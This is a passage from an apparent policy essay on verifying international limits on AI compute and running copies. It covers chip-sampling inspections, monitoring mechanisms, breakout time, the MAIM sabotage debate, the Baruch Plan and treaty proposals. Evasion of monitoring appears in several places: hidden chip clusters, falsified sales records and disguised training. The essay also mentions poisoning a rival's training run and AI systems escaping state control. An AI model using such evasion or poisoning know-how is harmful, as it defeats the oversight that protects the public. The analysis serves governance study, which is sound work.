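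The list would be least reliable for chips sold before monitoring began. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with old material, but they can sometimes reconstruct what happened to it. Their first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Baker notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the particles that enrichment leaves behind. Inspectors would have to rely largely on old sales records, which smugglers have had good reason to falsify.

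### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a state declares a million chips, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are missing. The chance that all 300 chips in a random sample are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At 16 chips per loaded set of weights and 100 streams per set, as in the earlier worked example, the missing chips could run 62,500 streams.

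Smaller losses require much larger checks:

| Missing chips | Streams they could run | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62,500 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 6,200 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 600 | 30,000 |

Inspectors would have to draw their sample from the state's whole list of chips. If the state had 20 data centres and removed all 10,000 chips from one of them, inspectors who visited only five at random would have a 75% chance of missing the removal, however carefully they counted.

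Inspectors would also have to decide how to interpret a missing chip. Chips break, and staff may throw them away without updating the records. If such mistakes affected 0.5% of chips, a check of 300 would find at least one missing about 78% of the time even when nobody had cheated. A check of 3,000 would be more informative, because inspectors could expect about 15 missing chips from mistakes alone and about 30 if 1% of all chips were missing.

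### What would count as a significant quantity?

The IAEA compares a loss of nuclear material with the amount that might be enough for one bomb. An equivalent threshold for chips would depend on what governments wanted to prevent. If they were worried about a race to run the most copies, they might set it at 5% or 10%. Losing 1% of a million chips would hardly matter in such a race, since the missing chips could run only 62,500 of the 6.25 million streams that the million can support. If governments were worried that a single copy could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold would have to be 16 chips, or perhaps eight of the newest ones. Inspectors would need to check nearly a fifth of the million chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 were gone.

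A limit on copies also needs much faster detection than a limit on training. If each of the 10,000 missing chips did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the American export rule of January 2025 began to cover a model. Inspectors who checked the list every three months would have a good chance of noticing before the training run ended. But the same chips could start running 62,500 streams of an existing model on the first day.

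### What are the declared chips doing?

Counting chips would be enough to verify a simple ceiling on copies. Inspectors would need more information if the agreement limited training runs, banned particular models, or restricted the copies working on military research.

Cloud companies already keep useful billing records, including which chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative, and rates these records as usable now. However, each company's records cover only its own machines, so they omit government data centres and can't show whether a customer has split work among several companies.

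Power meters are also available now. A large training run draws a lot of electricity for a long time, but a climate simulation can do the same, and nobody has published how often power readings would cause a false alarm. In one paper, software that combines power use with other signals, such as network traffic, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the paper reports no systematic tests against people deliberately disguising their work.

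Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing time, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose it declares jobs that used 7.1 million. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of those jobs on separate computers that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. The undeclared 100,000 chip-hours would equal about 139 chips working all month, which is too few for a large training run but enough for about 800 streams.

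This method is still a proposal. To use it, rivals would need to build computers that both trusted not to leak the model or its data. Repeating a job can also produce slightly different answers, so inspectors would need a way to reproduce the original run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several such methods in six layers, so that if a cheat got past one, another might still catch them. Security features inside the chips would record what each chip ran. Taps would read the data passing between chips, and external sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

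Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But engineers haven't yet built or tested many of the devices involved. Until engineers make substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the layers of verification based on chips and devices. The layers based on people could start sooner, though their success would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

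NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a hostile owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a purpose-built counter that would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. In April 2026 the paper listed such counters among the mechanisms without working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip and check its work. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

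Any of these devices could leak secrets to the inspectors. Daley wants equipment that reports only whether the inspected state is complying and lets that state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody knows whether the approach would work against a state with a large intelligence service. The nuclear record is encouraging. The IAEA handles a great deal of confidential information, and in a 1998 report that Baker quotes, the agency said there had been no substantiated leak since 1970.

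### Limits on training and limits on running copies

Most of this research is about training. Baker's 2023 study covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker and colleagues also cover the large-scale use of finished models, but only when it occupies thousands of chips for several months. A state with 1,000 chips would fall below that scale and could still run about 6,200 streams of a stolen or downloaded model.

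One promising check on training would not limit copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. The 128 chips in a group, for example, could exchange data freely with one another but send very little outside. A narrow connection can carry the text of many conversations, but not the much larger flow of data between chips training a model together. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that the group was not part of a large training run, but the same 128 chips could still run 800 streams.

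| Mechanism | Stage | Useful for a limit on training? | Useful for a limit on running copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | Methods exist | Yes | Yes, but only roughly |
| Cloud billing records | Exist | Yes, for cloud customers | Partly |
| Power meters | Exist | Roughly | Roughly |
| Software that recognises training | Exists; not proven against cheats | Yes | Very little |
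| Security features inside chips | Early versions exist; may not withstand a state | Yes | Yes, if they record which model runs |
| Restricted connections | Proposed, using mostly existing parts | Yes | No |
| Chips that report their location | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Proposed | Yes | Partly |
| Taps on data between chips | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Secure counters inside chips | Proposed | Yes | Yes, for the total amount of work |
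| Whistleblowers and interviews | Methods exist | Yes | Yes, but less for small sites |

Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, because inspectors would have to know about all the chips that ran it. They suggest keeping the weights inside one heavily guarded data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work for a new model whose weights had never left the building, but not for one that a developer had already published or a spy had already stolen.

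The same chips can run far more streams on short questions than on long tasks, so negotiators would probably do better to limit chips or chip-hours, which inspectors can check, than to limit copies.

### Sites and files that nobody has declared

Random checks can reveal that declared chips are missing, but not where they went or whether the state has others that it never declared. A large data centre is fairly easy to spot because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. A small one may look like any other building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports no known method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100 chips in the world. The 16 chips in the worked example would be almost as hard to find.

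Inspectors would therefore depend on people who knew about the site. The same paper lists 28 ways of detecting or discouraging forbidden AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among those for covert projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. But a small site might need only a few trusted staff, and if AI systems did most of the work, even fewer people would know enough to report it.

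Nuclear inspectors have also needed outside help. According to Baker, inspectors have investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three of those countries, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations. Negotiators of the original safeguards assumed that those agencies would discover any secret plants, but that assumption proved wrong in Iraq.

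Inspectors would need the right to enter any site they suspected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country had accepted. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections that the host may not refuse, though no member has ever requested one.

No inspection can rule out a stored copy, since the file could be on a drive in someone's safe, but inspectors might make it harder to use. Another idea in the same paper is to make all declared chips run only approved models. A hidden copy would then need undeclared chips, so inspectors would again have to look for chips, which is difficult but possible.

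### Would it be harder than nuclear inspection?

Baker thinks the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI agreements could fall to levels that governments have managed in nuclear arms control. He looked at objections raised in nuclear negotiations, including secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents. For each, he asked whether a successful nuclear inspection system had overcome a problem at least as hard. For instance, states have allowed cameras and foreign inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, so they might allow inspectors near AI chips. He roughly estimated in 2023 that visits to data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Companies have built many more data centres since then.

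His optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without compromising privacy or creating new security risks. Governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to expand it quickly once they had the political will. His conclusion applies only to rules on very large training runs, so it gives much less reason for confidence about a limit on running copies.

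Engineers have not finished developing the hardware that inspectors would need to verify a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Inspectors would also need access, and no government is known to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. The paper does argue for an achievable standard, under which chips would have to reveal tampering but not prevent it. The IAEA requires the same of its seals.

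Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that methods for verifying nuclear treaties will transfer to AI. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no similar measurement of AI could reveal a harmful outcome in advance. This is a serious objection to any agreement about what a model may be able to do, but less serious for a limit on chips, which inspectors can count by hand.

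Daley's doubts are harder to resolve with better equipment, which could even leave the two sides further from an agreement. Software that can detect a hidden training run in power records may also reveal a laboratory's schedule. The inspected state then has a reason to hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

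The parties to an agreement also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about risk, not technical calculations, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face similar arguments over what size of hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find, and how soon.

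Daley suggests that experts from rival countries test the equipment together before their governments settle on positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, which is far too long for AI. He also wants checks to continue during a model's training. If inspectors find a forbidden model only after a state has trained and copied it, they can report the violation, but the other side can no longer prevent it.

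## What could be done about a state that breaks the limits?

An inspector's report helps only if other governments can act on it before the violator gets what it wants. Governments have tried to stop nuclear programmes with diplomatic pressure, sanctions, sabotage and bombing, each of which works better the earlier it starts.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get a usable weapon after other states detect the violation. It largely determines whether sanctions can work, because sanctions take time to do damage. A state that still needs two years to build a bomb has to endure two years of lost trade and may give up, but one that needs only two weeks can finish before diplomats agree on sanctions. Any state that wants to punish it after that has to confront a nuclear power.

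Work that a state has already done shortens its breakout time. Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, using the formula

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a hypothetical plant can do 5,000 units of work a year. It wants 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in one significant quantity. With waste at 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% in the three cases, the sums come out like this:

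| Starting material | Work needed | Time at this plant |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,400 units | 13 months |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 1,200 units | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 62 units | 5 days |

A real state would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges and build the weapon. But uranium enriched to 60%, the level of Iran's stockpile, has already undergone nearly 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

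For AI, breakout time depends on which limit a state breaks. If inspectors found the 10,000 hidden chips from the earlier example three months into their 290-day training run, other governments would have about 200 days to apply pressure. A state that already had a model could start running copies at once, so its breakout time would be only as long as those copies took to produce something dangerous.

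### How fast would a cheat get away?

Shulman and Armstrong's worry that a secret intelligence explosion could put a cheating state beyond punishment depends on a large increase in the speed of research. Suppose sanctions take a year to have an effect. If AI systems make the violator's research twenty times faster, it does twenty years of work at the old pace in that year, while its rivals do one. If they make it one and a half times faster, it gains six months on them. American developers already have about that much of a lead over Chinese ones, and few people think it puts the United States beyond the reach of sanctions.

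Estimates differ widely on how quickly an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, could produce superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says most projections are months to years, but also cites a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days to weeks. At that speed sanctions would be hopeless, and even a military response might come too late. If it took several years, ordinary diplomacy would have a chance. A violator might also have to build what its AI systems had designed, and factories would be slower than the research.

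### What governments have done about nuclear violators

Referring a state to the Security Council is slow. The IAEA's board took fifteen months to refer Iran after declaring it in breach. A referral can lead to sanctions, but it doesn't itself slow uranium enrichment. The Council's permanent members can also veto penalties, a power that the Baruch Plan would have removed.

The UN has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country still has nuclear weapons. The sanctions began after it had built a bomb, when the most they could do was make the arsenal expensive to keep and enlarge.

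Sabotage can start earlier and needs no vote. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from MIRI, a research group that wants to forestall advanced AI altogether, says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The worm may have delayed Iran, but Iran still built up the stockpile it had by June 2025.

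Air strikes destroy more, but they have a mixed record too. An Israeli air strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq still wanted a weapon, and its secret programme came close to one within ten years. Nobody can say how much time the strike gained, because nobody knows how quickly Iraq would have progressed with the reactor intact.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Perry World House judged in 2026 that they had not yet succeeded in destroying Iran's nuclear facilities or forcing it to negotiate away its nuclear programme. The delay to the programme is hard to estimate while inspectors cannot check the uranium stockpile. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but Iran could move 440 kilograms of uranium in a truck. If it kept that material, a plant with a tenth of the capacity of the one in the table could enrich enough for a bomb in about 45 days.

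### The threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, which would use the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance, but they deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing what states can already do and have reason to do, and suggesting how to keep it from escalating. In their view, no major power would stand by while a rival built a system that could overcome its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks put the point more sharply in a later essay with Khoja, in which a section title suggests that building superintelligence could count as an act of war.

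The threats form an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI explains that escalating in steps gives the other side time to back down and lets the attacker see whether a mild attack was enough. Delaney gives examples in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. An attacker might hire local criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles. At the extreme, it might explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to ruin electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

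To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments discuss which projects they would not tolerate and tie their threats to specific national security interests. They also suggest that governments avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing a bid for dominance, and that they allow mutual inspections so that no state has to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone.

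MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

The comparison with Iran is less reassuring than it seems meant to be. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the attacks, but China and the United States have them. The attacks have not yet settled the matter even in Iran.

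### Can a state see what it is supposed to stop?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible threat, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt it has the other three, because a state might not be able to retaliate, its attack might fail, and it might lose control of its own AI systems, a risk that a missile in a silo doesn't pose.

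Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. Sabotage delays a project whether or not its owner finds out who did it. This answers the objection about attribution fairly well, but it is a much weaker answer to the one about visibility, since a state that plans to attack before anything has happened needs better intelligence than one that waits for missiles to appear on radar.

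Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside. MIRI points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training.

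Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten other targets, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but that would closely resemble blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also think states are well placed to watch each other. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most developers have weak security.

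### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. This would in effect limit the running of copies for one purpose. At the rate in the earlier worked example, 5,000 streams would need only 800 chips, which a state could hide. But the research would also need many more chips for experiments, and those would be easier to find.

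A rival could also approach the red line too gradually for anyone to say when it had crossed. AI systems already help researchers, and each new model does a little more of the work. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. MIRI adds that the distance from permitted use to a decisive advantage may be extremely short, because a model that is good at writing software is probably also good at AI research. A state that responded only after a rival crossed the red line would be acting about as late as it could.

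Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn the other side that it has gone too far.

Ambiguity probably makes governments cautious about rare, dramatic acts such as blacking out a country. It seems less suited to AI research, which companies do every working day. A government can't stop all of this research for fear of crossing an unstated limit, so it would have to guess which experiment might provoke an attack.

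### Escalation and the temptation to strike early

A state considering sabotage has to consider how its target might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that attacking an American data centre would be more dangerous than letting the project continue. The United States might then correctly treat a Chinese threat to attack as a bluff.

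Better computer security could make the danger worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to MAIM as an alternative to a race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war.

Governments also have an incentive to attack too soon. A project is easiest to stop while it is small and its owner has no advanced AI systems to defend it, so a government that expects to need sabotage at some point has reason to use it early, on weaker evidence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone disarm a nuclear power. A state that believed him would feel able to wait. But Karl Mueller points out in the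 same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, and Miles Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that the temptation exists with or without MAIM. They think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Sabotage short of war is at least better than that. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the race would be peaceful without MAIM, but it is a weaker defence of making pre-emption an accepted practice, because governments that now regard an attack on a data centre as outrageous would start to plan for one.

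Two papers look for ways to make attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict and partly to protect American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs projects to remain vulnerable.

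### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a problem with threatening sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. The threat deters only if it carries some penalty beyond the loss of the project.

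Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that breaks the limits would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres even if nobody attacked them, leaving less money for research. Refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, which could justify harsher action. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only steered a rival away from the riskiest methods.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. In the war games its essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. To threaten a rival with a loss big enough to outweigh its hope of world dominance, a state would probably have to go to the top of the escalation ladder and attack targets outside AI.

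Delaney, reviewing the debate, puts rough probabilities on the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to the guesses, since raising each by ten percentage points would give 39% and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

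### Sabotage against a file with many copies

MAIM works best against a training run in a known building. Suppose a state is on day 200 of a 290-day run when missiles destroy its 10,000 chips. It has no finished model and must replace the chips before it can continue. But developers save the weights regularly during training and can store copies elsewhere. If the state has a copy from day 199, it needs only 91 more days of training once it has replaced the chips.

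A cyberattack that leaves the chips intact causes less delay. MIRI notes that developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good version. An attack discovered after a week would set them back about a week.

Destroying a finished model's weights is nearly hopeless, because an attacker has to find and destroy every copy. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, would have a 60% chance of destroying all the copies if there were ten and an 8% chance if there were fifty. Sending fifty copies of the one-terabyte file in the earlier example, one after another on the same fast connection, would take about 11 hours.

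Chips are a better target because destroying only some of them still reduces the number of copies the owner can run. If an attacker destroyed 95% of the larger owner's 100,000 accelerators, that owner could run about 31,000 streams instead of 625,000. Its weights would be intact, but it would need new chips to recover the lost capacity. An attacker can also disable chips without destroying them by cutting the power, but only until someone restores it.

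An embargo would deny a violator new chips without violence. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the chips a violator already has would keep running. If a fifth of them failed or became obsolete each year, a state with 100,000 chips would still have 80,000 after one year, enough for 500,000 streams. An embargo would therefore be useful in a long competition but would do little about a violator that meant to use its copies next month.

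Bombing and embargoes would not stop a violator from using a small group of chips that nobody had found, so it might still run enough copies to attack a power grid.

Copying can occasionally help a saboteur. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so. If the code introduced a flaw into the weights before anyone copied them, every copy would carry it. The claim alone might stop an army from trusting its own model, because engineers would struggle to prove that it had no flaw.

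MAIM also makes it harder to limit the number of copies in the first place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that projects would need to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other private groups, but not so secure that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage them. Delaney accordingly suggests that those who favour MAIM should not want developers to aim for level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels. But spies who can get in to damage a model can usually steal it too, and the stolen copy is then out of reach of any attack on the original data centre.

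In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defended the proposal counted stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That is reasonable if the only worry is that one government will dominate the other. But theft undermines efforts to limit the spread of dangerous models, because two states then hold the weights and a third could steal them from either.

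MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could then see a violation sooner and would act before there was a new model to copy. States would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time. Even then, the line would apply only to future models and chips, so a state could keep running its existing models on the chips it already owned.

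## Would rival states accept such limits?

Sabotage and sanctions would matter less if rivals agreed on limits that both wanted to keep. Governments discussed a drastic agreement of this kind when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States had to decide what to propose. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, sought ideas from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the board's thinking, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

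The consultants didn't think inspection would be enough. If countries owned their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for, and a government could change its mind after they left. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make the inspectors' job much easier, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would need perhaps a year to make bombs, and its rivals would have plants on their territory too.

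President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country should be able to veto its own punishment in the Security Council. Acheson thought removing the veto added nothing, since punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and hand over its secrets in stages, once the controls were working.

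Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban the bomb, and the United States would destroy its stock within three months. Each government would then pass its own laws against violations. The proposal kept the veto and included no international inspectors.

In 1946, the American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons each left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and its first reactor started on 25 December. On 30 December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union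 and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, which never came.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study Hatz reviews, blame the loss of early support on the growing Cold War, governments' attachment to sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. They think secrecy made officials' deliberations worse and weakened the trust an agreement needed. But they also see 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when the shock of the bomb made leaders consider ideas that would normally have sounded naive. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the plan's terms. They think Moscow rejected it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI would look just as unfair to its rivals.

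Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin had already ordered a bomb and may have wanted one regardless. Still, the dispute over who should go first would be even harder to settle for AI. Inspectors in 1946 could have watched the United States dismantle its bombs. If an American government promised to hand over its best models in the last stage of an agreement, nobody could confirm that it hadn't kept a copy, though it could more credibly hand over chips.

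### What had changed by 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required less of the countries that had nuclear weapons. It let them keep those weapons and did not limit the Soviet Union's veto in the UN Security Council.

By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. In August 1967 the American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what "AI stability"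 means and see a benefit in restraint.

In 2026, the United States doesn't have the monopoly on advanced AI that it had on nuclear weapons in 1946, because Chinese developers are perhaps six or seven months behind. But neither government seems to believe that they have reached a stalemate. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen summit in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his preferred abbreviation for AI). A government that expects one side to win has less reason to accept limits that would leave the two sides even.

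The United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, much as the Cold War superpowers both wanted few states to have nuclear weapons. They therefore seem more likely to agree on restricting third parties than on limiting the copies each runs itself. Such an agreement would have a downside for China, though, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which terrorists can also download.

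### Three proposals for AI

Several writers have adapted nuclear bargains to AI. "Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. As Hatz summarises the proposal, member countries would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI developers, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and together restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

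Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) discuss a regime called "NPT+", short for nonproliferation plus norms of use. A few states would keep the most dangerous AI technology but accept rules on how to use it, and the others would not have it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, while admitting that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

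The third proposal, a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, would stop the race rather than manage it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at declared, monitored sites. Governments would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models. MIRI concedes the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

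| Proposal | What the leading states give up | What other states give up | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Their bombs and secrets, in stages | Their own mines and enrichment plants | Safer nuclear work under licence |
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated development; some of the benefits | Unregulated development, or else access to chips | A share of the benefits |
| NPT+ | Some uses of the technology | The technology itself | Rules on how the holders use it |
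| MIRI's draft | New leading models | The chance to build their own | Existing models; protection from superintelligence |

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ training operations is very low by present standards, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the American export rule of January 2025. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the proposed limit.

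The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while the 10,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would need three days. But 16 chips are enough to run 100 streams of a trillion-parameter model, so the draft allows a small owner to run a stolen or downloaded model of that size.

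China could reasonably ask whether MIRI's treaty would lock in an American lead. A halt to training would roughly freeze the gap between the two countries' best models, and the country with more chips could still run more copies. But a halt would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead. China's leaders might accept the treaty if they expected to lose the race, but would probably refuse it if they expected to catch up.

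"Chips for Peace" would offer chips to states that join, so it depends on how much outsiders want them. The best chip China can buy with a licence is NVIDIA's H200. Reuters reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them as it tried to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. The offer will be worth less to China as that industry catches up. It is also worth nothing if joining doesn't bring the chips, and Trump has said he would be content to sell China none.

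A poorer country might find the bargain more attractive. Suppose the members had a million chips and let outsiders use 5% of them. By the earlier example's figures, those 50,000 chips could run 312,500 streams, far more than most countries could run themselves. But the members would still own the chips and could cut off access in a dispute, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June.

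Handing over the chips themselves carries the opposite danger. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls Atoms for Peace a discouraging precedent because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor meant for peaceful use, supports this view.

### Equal ceilings or equal cuts?

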